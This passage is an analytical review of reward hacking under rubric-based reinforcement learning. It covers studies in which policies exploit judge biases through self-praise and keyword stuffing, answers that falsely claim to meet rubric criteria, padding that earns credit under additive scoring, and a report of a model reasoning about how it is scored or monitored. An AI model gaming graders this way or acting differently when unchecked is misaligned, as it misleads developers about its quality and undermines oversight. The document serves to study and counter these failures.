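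In ordinary training, it is hard to study how a policy exploits a judge's biases, because a judge may have many of them and nobody knows exactly what they are. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by adding known biases to a judge. Their system, CHERRL, computes

reward = clean score + 0.5b,

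where the clean score comes from a judge that uses the normal rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 if it doesn't. The developers can then track the clean score separately while the policy trains on the combined reward. As a check on the clean score, two of the paper's authors graded answers from 24 training steps themselves, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

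Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about medicine. On each dataset, they separately tested four biases, which rewarded particular words, a friendly tone, a fixed layout, and self-praise such as a closing statement that the answer fully meets the user's needs.

In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias. Wang and colleagues dated the onset to the step when the combined reward had clearly moved away from the clean score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They suspected that the policy would find a bias sooner if the feature accompanied good answers early in training. To measure this, they used the odds ratio:

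odds ratio = (odds that a successful answer has the feature) / (odds that an unsuccessful answer has it).

An answer counted as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the feature is associated with success, and a ratio below 1 with failure. In the objection example, the odds are 80 to 20 for good arguments and 30 to 70 for weak ones, so the ratio is about 9.3. The table gives the ratios over the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation began.

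| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, the policy started exploiting features earlier when their odds ratios were higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers good. If the feature accompanies bad answers, they think training for better answers works against it, so the policy takes longer to learn that it earns a bonus. But a low ratio only delayed exploitation, since the policy still learned self-praise, which was associated with failure on both datasets.

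The evidence for this explanation is limited. With three biases per dataset, both datasets would match this pattern by chance one time in 36. Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus in two of the runs and report that the relationship held at every size, but their figures don't seem to support this. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the fixed layout had a higher odds ratio than the particular words in medicine but a much later onset. These two biases come from different datasets, so other differences may be responsible.

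One such difference is how easily the policy can produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked the model for each feature, it succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time with words, tone and self-praise, but only 66 percent with the layout. The layout was also the slowest to spread once exploitation had begun. The two runs without exploitation rewarded a friendly tone in instruction following and the fixed layout in medicine. Wang and colleagues think both features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover the bonus in time.

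Exploiting a bias could also make the model worse at its task. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean score, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. Training with the bonuses for words and tone still raised its score, but by less than clean training did.

If the pattern extends to moral arguments, policies would exploit marks such as mentioning an objection early, because these marks accompany good reasoning. But an odds ratio of 9.3 is far outside the range that Wang and colleagues tested. Early exploitation might also be hard to notice, since the arguments could be improving while the policy learns the mark.

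### Changing one feature at a time

To test whether an ordinary judge rewards a mark of good argument, an investigator can edit that one feature in a set of arguments, keep the reasoning the same, and have the judge grade both versions. The average difference between the grades will be close to zero if the judge only makes random errors, and will shift if the judge rewards the feature. If each grade has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two grades has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The average over 100 pairs then has a standard error of about 0.14, so a shift of 0.3 would probably be detectable.

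Grading the same text again can also help to separate the two effects. An argument that won because of a random error will tend to score lower when a judge with independent errors regrades it, while one that won because it had a mark of good argument will also score highly with another judge that rewards that mark.

Researchers make such edits in several ways. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which tests judges under different conditions, uses a language model to polish the style of both answers in a pair, or to make only the worse answer about 50 percent longer by adding redundant material. It instructs the model to preserve the facts, logic and conclusions. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) adds a second model that checks whether an edited sentence still makes the same claim about the same cases.

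Experiments like these can contradict what correlations suggest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two versions of a judge and found that length and style were the strongest observable predictors of which texts they would grade differently. The researchers then had a model edit the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps between the two grades, either shortening them to about 70 percent of their length or removing the hedging and emphasis. Neither edit had a detectable effect on the gap, and the results ruled out effects larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. Length and style therefore helped predict the disagreement without causing it. Both versions could still have rewarded length equally, since that would not affect the gap.

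A good judge should also change its grade when the substance changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore includes both edits that should change the grade and changes in layout, wording and length that shouldn't. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the conversation and rubric the same but edited the answer to reverse whether it met the criterion. The judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs. Ambiguous criteria or faulty edits may explain some of the failures, but the judge often seems to have responded to something other than whether the answer met the criterion.

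In the promise example, an investigator could take the objection that Answer B raises but doesn't answer and add it to Answer A, the short argument with real reasoning. A lenient judge using the six-item rubric would raise A's score from 4/6 to 5/6. A holistic grader might raise its grade too, which would reveal a preference that isn't in any written criterion. The investigator could then remove A's explanation of why the promise outweighs the patients' interests and check whether the grade falls.

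In moral arguments, it can be difficult to change a mark of good argument without changing the reasoning. "One should probably keep the promise" is a weaker claim than "one should keep the promise," so removing the hedge also changes the conclusion. Adding an objection without a reply may make the argument worse, because it leaves readers with an unanswered reason for doubt. If the grade stays the same after that edit, the judge may still be giving credit for mentioning an objection, and that credit may be offsetting a penalty the argument deserves.

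## Adversarial effects: writing for the judge

The people who wrote essays to mislead e-rater knew how the program worked and meant to fool it. A language model in training can learn to produce similar text without that knowledge or intention. Whether it has them affects what a developer should expect it to do next.

### When is a policy an adversary?

Selection can lead a policy to exploit a judge's mistakes even if the policy has no information about the judge. For example, if a lenient judge counts the phrase "having carefully weighed both sides" as actual weighing, training will make the phrase more common in answers about the promise to the dying friend.

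Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who work on measuring whether models seek reward, mention a simpler case in which a system learned something other than what its training seemed to teach. A game-playing agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. It learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, and nobody could have told the difference from its score.

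A policy could instead represent its grader and choose its words based on what it expects the grader to reward. It would then be an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, since it would have an aim of its own. Blind selection can reinforce only the grading mistakes that some answer happens to trigger during training, but this policy could guess at a weakness that no answer had yet exploited. It could also write differently when it expected no check. A reference judge would then be less useful, because the answers it graded might not be typical of the rest.

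In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this, but that is no longer a safe assumption about the strongest models. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined the reasoning that its model o3 wrote during part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model reasoned increasingly often about how its work would be scored or monitored, which the post calls metagaming. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which it mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this part of its training included no such tests. In one scenario, it speculated that another language model might be scoring its answer for believability, or that the training environment might check for certain keywords.

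This is good evidence that a capable model can represent a grader, but weaker evidence that it will exploit one. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training. In many tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high, but the model's written reasoning didn't clearly explain why it took them. The model was also sometimes wrong about what earned a reward. None of the scenarios involved grading moral arguments.

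A model's written reasoning may also not reflect how it actually reasons. In a test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of samples late in this training to 2.7 percent in the released model. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. Most rubric experiments use much smaller models, for which the 2022 assumption may still hold.

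### How much new credit is undeserved

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's apparent improvement came from mistakes by the judge. They first compared the verdicts of several possible training judges with the majority verdict of their panel of three stronger models. The judges and the panel graded the untrained model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The table gives each kind of mistake as a percentage of all verdicts.

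| Judge | Medicine: wrongly passed | Medicine: wrongly failed | Science: wrongly passed | Science: wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All four judges were more often too lenient than too strict, and the weakest judge was lenient most of the time it was wrong. They then trained the same small model separately against GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, and GPT-OSS-120B, the strong one. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts in each field. A criterion counted as newly passed if the training judge passed it now but had not passed it at the previous check. The measure of exploitation was

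exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly passed criteria).

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose for two larger, more capable policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Under the weak judge in medicine, both started near 39 percent and climbed by about 25 points.

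Part of the exploitation rate reflects ordinary error. The panel judged that the original model's medical answers met about 29 percent of the criteria by weight. Combined with the error rates in the table, this implies that about 16 percent of the strong judge's passes and about 31 percent of the weak judge's were mistakes before training began. By this rough comparison, the strong judge's exploitation rate seems to have stayed close to its usual error rate, while the weak judge's rose to about twice its usual error rate.

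The rate can also rise because real improvement slows. Suppose 61 of 100 new passes are deserved and 39 are not. If deserved passes later fall to 21 while undeserved ones stay at 39, the rate rises from 39 to 65 percent, even though the policy is gaining undeserved credit no faster than before.

By other measures, the answers improved at first but got somewhat worse later in training. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The weak judge's own score kept rising during that decline. On HealthBench, which a different model graded, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

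The panel's verdicts may also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts, using an average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. On medical answers, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100, the strong training judge 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel that checked it, so some of the verdicts counted as mistakes may have been correct. But the answers came from older GPT-4 models that had never been trained against either judge. The weak judge would probably do worse on answers from a model trained against it.

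### Three kinds of mistake

In 53,447 cases across the four main training runs, the training judge passed a newly credited criterion and the whole panel rejected it. A language model read the judges' explanations and described what the training judge had failed to check, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples in the table apply these types to the promise.

| Mistake | Share | How it might look in a moral argument |
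|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a comparison of the two claims and a reason for the result. The answer states which claim is stronger but gives no reason. |
| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why the promise still binds after the friend's death. The answer calls breaking it a betrayal, and the judge fills in the missing premise. |
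| Related content counts as the required content | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a reply to the objection that the dead cannot be harmed. The answer discusses the family's grief. |

The first type occurred even though the grading instructions required the judge to fail any criterion with a missing part. A developer could split such criteria in two, which should help when the parts are separate facts. It would help less with criterion 4, where a reason is useful only if it supports the comparison. A judge checking the halves separately might accept a comparison in one paragraph and an unrelated reason in another.

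The second type is especially awkward for moral arguments, because people usually leave some premises unstated and a fair reader supplies them. Answer A, the short argument with real reasoning, never states the general premise that people ought to keep their promises. A judge that supplied no premises would mark it down for omitting something nearly every reader accepts, while one that supplied them generously could credit Answer B, the polished survey of topics, with a reason it never offered.

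The shares of the three types hardly changed during training and were similar in both fields and under both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that training produced more of the same errors. This fits blind selection better than it fits a policy that keeps producing new strategies.

It isn't strong evidence against an adversary, however. The categories are broad enough that a new trick could fall into an existing category. For example, an answer that claims to contain a proof without giving one would probably count as unstated content. The stable shares may also reflect which requirements are hard for any judge to check, and a policy that deliberately looked for weaknesses would find the same ones.

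A more direct test would change only the policy's information about the grading. In a similar test, OpenAI told the model in one version that a high score would block its deployment, and in another that a low score would. Reasoning about being evaluated became much more common during training in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform, but not in the second. For moral arguments, researchers could tell a policy either that its grader liked long answers or that it disliked them, and then compare the lengths of its answers. The policy might just be following what sounded like an instruction, so the test would also need a version in which the information came from somewhere other than the prompt.

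### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Calling three strong judges at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. The current policy receives a prompt together with its rubric and writes ten answers.
2. The system calculates how probable the policy finds each answer when it can see the rubric, as an average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word).
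3. It repeats the calculation for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. It subtracts the first figure from the second and averages the result over all the answers to 300 prompts.

The gap is normally negative because these answers are less probable under the policy without the rubric. A gap of −0.2 means each token is typically about 18 percent less probable. As the gap approaches zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

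In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could therefore have used the gap to decide when to stop. The weak judge's own score would not have helped, because it was highest at or near the end of training.

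The panel gave the original model 0.75 when it could see the medical rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge raised the score without the rubric to 0.38 at most. The model could already supply most of the required content when shown the rubric, so lack of ability doesn't explain why it came to rely on undeserved credit.

This measure can show that a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not that the criteria are wrong. Under the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept improving until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. In the promise example, a model given the six-item rubric may well write something like Answer B. The gap would then improve as training made all its answers resemble B. The method also needs explicit criteria to put in the prompt, which a holistic grader doesn't provide.

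### Answers that vouch for themselves

Some answers earn credit by claiming to deserve it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning with rubrics. In one, the small model learned to copy complete answers from a larger model, the teacher, which could see the rubric and was told to maximize its score. In the other, the small model wrote its own answers without seeing the rubric, and at each token it learned to match the next-token probabilities of the teacher, which could see the rubric.

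After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2 percent of answers from the model that had copied the teacher and 1.7 percent from the other model. On a question that asked for a physics derivation, the first model wrote that its answer presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave the answer full marks. The second model wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

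The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. The first model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The second model's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but a small drop was almost guaranteed because just 1.7 percent of its answers were regraded. When a different judge applied similar rules to every answer in a separate comparison, the second method still scored highest.

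These answers address the grader openly, but that doesn't show that the policy represented a grader. Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher, which did have information about the rubric, may have put some such claims in its answers. The small model could have copied them without representing a grader, and reinforcement learning would then have favored them because the judge accepted them.

Changing the teacher's instructions led to a different problem. When the teacher had to write a complete answer and was not told to maximize its score, the small model learned to write outlines of what to discuss or provide. One outline about computer storage got 30 out of 30 without explaining anything. By the last check, a simple rule flagged 42.6 percent of the answers as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

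Developers could easily apply the requirement to quote evidence to moral arguments. After the judge had regraded the answers, a further check removed credit if a quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. That check lowered the average only from 0.422 to 0.404, so nearly all of the change came from the judge's new verdicts. The new instructions both warned the judge about unsupported claims and required quotations, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

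Answer B's statement that it carefully weighed both sides is a claim of this kind. A judge that had to quote the weighing could quote only that statement from B, but from Answer A it could quote the argument that money can nearly always do more good elsewhere. However, the policy could add a sentence such as "the promise matters more because trust is more important." This sentence is easy to quote and looks like a reason, though it mostly restates the verdict. A quotation also can't show that an argument is consistent or avoids a fault, because the evidence is the whole text. Wang and colleagues let the judge cite the whole answer in such cases, which leaves nothing specific to check.

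### Persuading a holistic grader

A bad argument can get a high grade from a holistic grader if it sounds convincing, even though the grader has no checklist that a policy can satisfy item by item. Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9 to the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia, which human raters scored at or near 0. Training a policy on such grades would make decisive-sounding objections more common, whether or not they were correct. This would happen even if the policy had no intention to deceive, because training rewards convincing answers either way.

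A judge may also favor conclusions it already accepts. Suppose 60 percent of a policy's answers recommend keeping the promise, 40 percent recommend breaking it, and all are equally well argued. If the judge adds a bonus b to the first group's scores, the mean rises by 0.6b and the standard deviation is about 0.49b. GRPO therefore gives the first group an advantage of +0.82 and the second −1.22, however small the bonus is.

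The bonus has less effect if quality also varies. When the standard deviation of quality is ten times b, the average advantages are only about +0.04 and −0.06. But each keeps the same sign in every round, so the policy could drift toward the judge's verdict without arguing for it any better. The developer would see higher grades and might conclude that the model's moral reasoning had improved.

A checklist that only requires a verdict rewards agreement with the judge less directly. But the judge may still accept a reason more readily when the conclusion fits its moral views, so a checklist can reduce this bias on simple items while leaving it on the items that require judgment, which matter most to the argument.

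The two formats may also affect tone differently. The promise rubric encourages a stock admission of doubt, whereas a holistic judge might treat confidence as a sign of understanding and reward a policy for leaving doubts out, or might just as well reward a modest tone. A developer with only an overall grade would have to edit the argument's tone and grade it again to find out which tone the judge rewards.

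Persuasion may be harder for a reference judge to catch than undeserved credit on a checklist. When a weak judge passes a criterion because it overlooked a missing part, a stronger judge can catch the error by checking the text. There is no similar way to check whether an argument should have been convincing. A reference judge that shares the training judge's moral views, or finds the same style impressive, could be convinced for the same reasons.

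### Finding weaknesses before training

A fixed checklist is a stable target. Each additional item the judge passes raises an additive score, so training can reinforce separate tricks for separate items, and similar items appear in the rubrics for many prompts. A holistic grade makes the contribution of any one sentence less clear, which may slow this kind of learning but doesn't prevent it, because selection based only on the grade can reinforce a feature without any record of why it helped.

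The separate verdicts also make a checklist easier to examine. Mahmoud and colleagues could use them to locate individual mistakes and read the judge's explanation for each. A holistic judge can explain its grade too, but an explanation given afterwards may not describe how the judge reached the grade, as Sadler observed of human markers.

Developers can look for weaknesses in a checklist before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model in several roles. The model first tries to write a seriously flawed answer that meets every criterion. It then confirms that the flaw is real and important, and revises the rubric so that the flawed answer loses credit. A review checks that the other valid criteria are still in place. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

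One example is a question about the capital of France. The initial rubric checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also checked the continent.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on benchmark pairs of answers labeled with the better one. Accuracy in identifying the better answer was 70.1 percent with rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question and 77.1 percent with the revised rubrics. It was 72.8 percent when sample answers were written without trying to exploit the rubric, so deliberately looking for flaws seems to have helped. In reinforcement learning, the revised rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

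For the promise rubric, the procedure might produce something like Answer B and add a requirement that the verdict depend on a stated reason. But somebody first has to recognize that B is seriously flawed. A reference work can settle where Paris is, but whether a moral argument is flawed is left to the overall judgment of the model in the second role. If that model rated B highly, it would report no flaw and the rubric would not change. If it marked B down for its conclusion, it might add a criterion that penalized good arguments for the same view. A developer could at least read the new criterion and object to it.

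## Experiments that score the same criteria one by one or as a whole

Training on a rubric can make a model's answers worse because of flaws in the criteria, the judge, or the formula that turns many verdicts into one reward. With a weighted sum, points for easy criteria can make up for missing a decisive one, which is known as compensation. Several experiments test the effect of compensation by keeping the criteria fixed and changing only the scoring method.

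### How easy points replace a hard one

In the promise example, two easy points put Answer B, the polished survey of topics, ahead of Answer A, the short argument with real reasoning, even under a strict judge. A developer could raise the weight of criterion 4, which requires an answer to weigh the two claims. But criterion 4 would have to count for more than all the others combined to guarantee that no answer could make up for skipping it. It would need more than 5 points in the six-item list and more than 29 in a list of 30, which would make the rubric close to a single question.

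Training makes compensation more likely because some points are easier to earn. Suppose weighing the claims and admitting doubt are each worth one point, and the policy succeeds one time in ten when it tries to weigh the claims and nine times in ten when it tries to admit doubt. Trying to weigh the claims then adds 0.1 points on average, while trying to admit doubt adds 0.9. GRPO will therefore mostly reinforce admitting doubt, even if the rubric's author cares much more about weighing the claims.

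In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed jobs in which some tasks are easier to measure than others. They showed that paying for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the rest, so weaker incentives or even a fixed wage may work better. For example, a bonus for test scores could lead teachers to neglect creative thinking. The comparison with rubrics is imperfect, because fatigue doesn't limit a policy and criterion 4, unlike the unrewarded tasks, does earn a point. But an answer has limited room and training has a limited number of updates, so easy points can still crowd out reasoning.

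*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence depends both on its weight and on the gap between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that don't. Suppose a judge passes 95 percent of answers that reach a verdict and 5 percent of those that don't, a gap of 0.9. On criterion 4, it passes 95 percent of answers that weigh the claims and 65 percent of those that only say they do, a gap of 0.3. Even with equal weights, reaching a verdict then raises the expected score three times as much as weighing the claims.

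Equalizing these gaps doesn't necessarily help. When Fan and colleagues rescaled one judge's scores so that every criterion had the same gap, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly because rescaling magnified the noise on criteria with small gaps. They defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so their test can't show whether that number is a good measure of quality.

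### Four ways to score the same medical criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most detailed comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts with roughly 30 criteria each, using the model Doubao-mini as the judge. After 300 steps, DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers in two ways:

- **Coverage** is the HealthBench score under the criteria written for each conversation. It resembles the score that training raises.
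- **Appropriateness** is the score on a separate set of criteria written by physicians and not used in training. They ask whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

The researchers compared additive scoring with three alternatives. The first kept the wording of the criteria but sorted them into all-or-nothing groups. The second was whole-list scoring. The third was the paper's own method, ProRubric, in which a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph with a failure clause. The figures for trained models are averages of three runs.

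| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole-list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Additive scoring raised coverage by 5.5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28.1. Grouping the criteria avoided about a third of that loss and whole-list scoring avoided 38 percent, both without reducing coverage. Since the judge read the full list in the additive runs too, the advantage of whole-list scoring comes from giving one rating instead of adding up separate verdicts.

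One test prompt was just "My baby has a fever." The model trained with additive scoring replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria. One criterion was that the referral not be so wordy or indirect that it might distract the user from seeking care. The ProRubric model's answer was about half as long and met both.

A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed a similar pattern. Its appropriateness score fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 with additive training, about 41 with grouped criteria, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with whole-list scoring.

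In DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratings, all the medical models trained by reinforcement learning scored lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. The better formats mainly slowed the decline. The researchers repeated two of the setups and tested the models during training. With additive training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. With ProRubric, it was 50.3 at step 50 and 35.3 at the end.

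Requiring every criterion in a group to hold doesn't seem essential. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and one that merged the whole rubric into a single paragraph reached 36.9. In both versions, as in whole-list scoring, no criterion earns points on its own. With the merged rubric, however, about two thirds of the groups of sampled answers provided no training signal because every answer in the group got the same reward. Coverage was also slightly lower, at 33.5.

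The results also depend on which judge scores appropriateness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), but did worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). The table shows how two other judges scored the same models.

| Training reward | GPT-5.6-luna | Doubao-lite |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 33.7 | 78.0 |
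| Additive | 14.4 | 69.8 |
| Grouped, same wording | 22.4 | 73.9 |
| Whole-list | 21.6 | 77.8 |
| ProRubric | 20.3 | 75.9 |

All three judges ranked additive scoring last, but the best alternative varied by judge. Whole-list scoring caused almost no loss when judged by Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the training judge.

Training on the medical data doesn't necessarily make the model worse. Fine-tuning it to imitate ready-made answers from the same collection of rubric data raised appropriateness to 66.3. Each of those answers had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so mild selection with a rubric is at least compatible with appropriate answers. But this doesn't show that the selection helped, because the answers may have been good for other reasons.

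### Editing answers before training

The researchers also looked for compensation in the reward itself. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and recorded how much each reward changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Edit | Additive | Grouped | Whole-list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
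| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under additive scoring, naming an item raised the score by 7.3 points and deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. An answer could therefore drop its most important recommendation, mention one more condition or treatment, and still score higher. In the other formats, naming an item added much less, and in two of them the needless test lowered the score.

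However, no format penalized the missing advice much. The loss was 1.2 points under whole-list scoring, about as large as the effect of a paraphrase. The test is therefore better at explaining why the alternatives resist name-dropping than how they would protect a decisive recommendation. The losses may have been small because many of the original answers had already failed the criteria that the advice would have satisfied.

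A calculation shows how grouping changes the incentive. Under additive scoring with six equal criteria, raising the chance of meeting any one of them by a percentage point adds about 0.17 points to the expected score, on a scale from 0 to 100. With groups, the gain also depends on how likely the rest of the group is to hold. Suppose criteria 1, 2, 4 and 5 of the promise rubric form a group worth four sixths of the total. The policy meets criteria 1, 2 and 5 with a probability of 0.9 each and criterion 4 with a probability of 0.1, all independently. One more percentage point on criterion 4 then adds

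(4/6) × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.49 points,

while one more on criterion 1 adds

(4/6) × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.05 points.

The reward for learning to weigh the claims is now nine times the reward for getting better at explaining the promise. But this scoring works only if the judge can recognize real weighing, and it can make learning harder at first. If the policy met each of the four criteria only one time in ten, improving on any one of them by a percentage point would add less than 0.001 points.

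### Shorter answers, smaller changes and different weights

The content of the answers seems to have affected their appropriateness more than their length did. The additive model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. Halving the maximum length during training made them 42 percent shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged, at 27.1 compared with 26.0. Whole-list scoring produced answers nearly as long as additive scoring did, but their appropriateness was 10.7 points higher.

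Another common safeguard is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. With additive scoring, weak penalties reduced coverage without improving appropriateness much. A strong penalty restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the model had learned little. ProRubric with a moderate penalty did better, scoring 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would still lead additive scoring by at least 5 points of appropriateness under the strong penalty, but it led by 4.3.

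Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and subtracted points for needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than with the original weights. Tripling criterion 4 had reversed the order in the promise example, but that list had only six items. Only 13.5 percent of the medical criteria were critical. If all the weights had started equal, tripling those would have given them less than two fifths of the positive weight and left most of it on other criteria.

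Adding a single criterion worked much better. The criterion was whether the response answered the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with additive scoring, from 36.7 to 44.1 with whole-list scoring and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric, without reducing coverage. Under additive scoring, this one broad judgment about the whole answer helped nearly as much as grouping all the other criteria. A rubric for moral arguments could similarly include a criterion for whether every part of the answer helps support its verdict.

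The gain is less impressive because the added criterion and the appropriateness measure test nearly the same thing. The criterion also seems to detect padding better than errors. The training judge failed 54 percent of the untrained model's answers on it. The failure rate rose to 82 percent after an edit added rubric terms, but only to 57 percent after an edit deleted the answer's key sentence.

### Different results in science, dialogue and writing

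To compare subjects, the researchers used four general criteria for appropriateness. An answer should address the main request first, adapt to the user's situation, include only useful material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the scores from one training run on 200 prompts per subject.

| Subject | Untrained | Additive | Grouped | Whole-list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
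| Dialogue | 45.6 | 38.2 | 45.9 | 43.8 | 44.9 |
| Science | 52.2 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 51.0 |
| Writing | 38.9 | 58.4 | 59.9 | 66.0 | 64.1 |

In dialogue, all three alternatives recovered most or all of the loss. In science, only ProRubric did, which suggests that rewriting the criteria mattered there too. Writing improved under every format. Two more runs of whole-list scoring gave similar results in dialogue and smaller gains in science.

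The incentives also differed by subject. Naming an item raised the additive reward by 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, but had no detectable benefit in science or writing. Science criteria often required actual work, such as deriving a threshold energy, and 195 of 300 naming edits left the science reward unchanged. However, adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the additive reward in every subject, by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science.

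Credit for naming is a case of causal Goodhart. A doctor who analyzes a case well will mention the relevant conditions, but mentioning them doesn't produce a good analysis. Credit for further correct material is mainly extremal Goodhart, since additions may improve a short answer but eventually clutter it. In science, appropriateness fell by an average of 11.2 points over three runs even though naming didn't raise scores, so extremal effects alone could cause a decline. In medicine, where both kinds of addition raised scores substantially, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points.

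ProRubric reduces the causal problem more than the extremal one. When researchers added controlled amounts of material to 35 medical answers, the reward rose by 41.4 points under additive scoring and by 48.8 under ProRubric. This helps explain why appropriateness still fell with ProRubric, although more slowly.

These two mechanisms may not explain the whole decline in medicine. Before training, Doubao-lite passed the answers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them on 27.5 percent of the physician criteria. After additive training, this happened on 44 to 46 percent. Some of the increase may be undeserved credit from a lenient judge. The subjects' rubrics also differ in length and in their use of negative weights, so four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the task.

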